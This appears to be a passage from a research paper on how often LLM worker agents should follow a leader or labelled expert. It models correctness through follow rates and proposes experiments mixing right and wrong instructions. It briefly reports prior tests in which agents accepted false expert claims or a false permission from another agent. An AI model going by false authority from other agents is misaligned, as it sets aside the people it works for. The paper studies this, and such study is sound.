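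$$pa + (1-p)(1-b).$$

Suppose the leader is right in 70% of its disagreements with a worker. A worker that follows the leader 90% of the time when the leader is right and 20% of the time when the leader is wrong follows it 69% of the time overall and ends up right 87% of the time. A worker that follows the leader 69% of the time whether or not the leader is right ends up right only 58% of the time. A study that counted only how often the workers followed the leader would find no difference between them.

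For a worker that can't tell good instructions from bad ones, $a$ and $b$ are equal. Following the leader more often then helps only if $p$ is above one half. With $p = 0.7$, the second worker would improve from 58% to 70% by always obeying. With $p = 0.4$, it would be right 40% of the time if it always obeyed and 60% if it always ignored the leader.

Most of the existing experiments each measure only one of the two rates. In the team discussions, the named experts had better information than the other agents, so those experiments show how often agents fail to follow good advice. Wang and Mannby's "experts" always argued for a wrong answer, and the permission in Zhang's test was always false, so those two show how often agents accept false claims. The experiments also use different models and tasks, so nobody can combine their results to get $a$ and $b$ for any one agent.

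An experimenter could measure both by giving the same agents a mix of right and wrong instructions from a peer, a labelled expert or a leader who can reject their work. In half of the cases, the agents could check the evidence themselves. *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) offers a suitable starting point because its teams have the same roles, instructions, tools, models and data, and differ only in one link of authority between a manager and a worker. It tests whether that authority improves the work, so an experimenter would still have to add instructions known to be right or wrong.

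The same method would work for leaders and for people. A leader could receive true and false reports from workers with different labels, and a person could receive summaries in which the experimenter had changed some of the figures. Both should also be able to ask for the evidence, though asking should use up time or tokens. A reader who accepts nine summaries out of ten may be careless or may have a good leader, and the experimenter would need to count the false summaries among the nine to know which.
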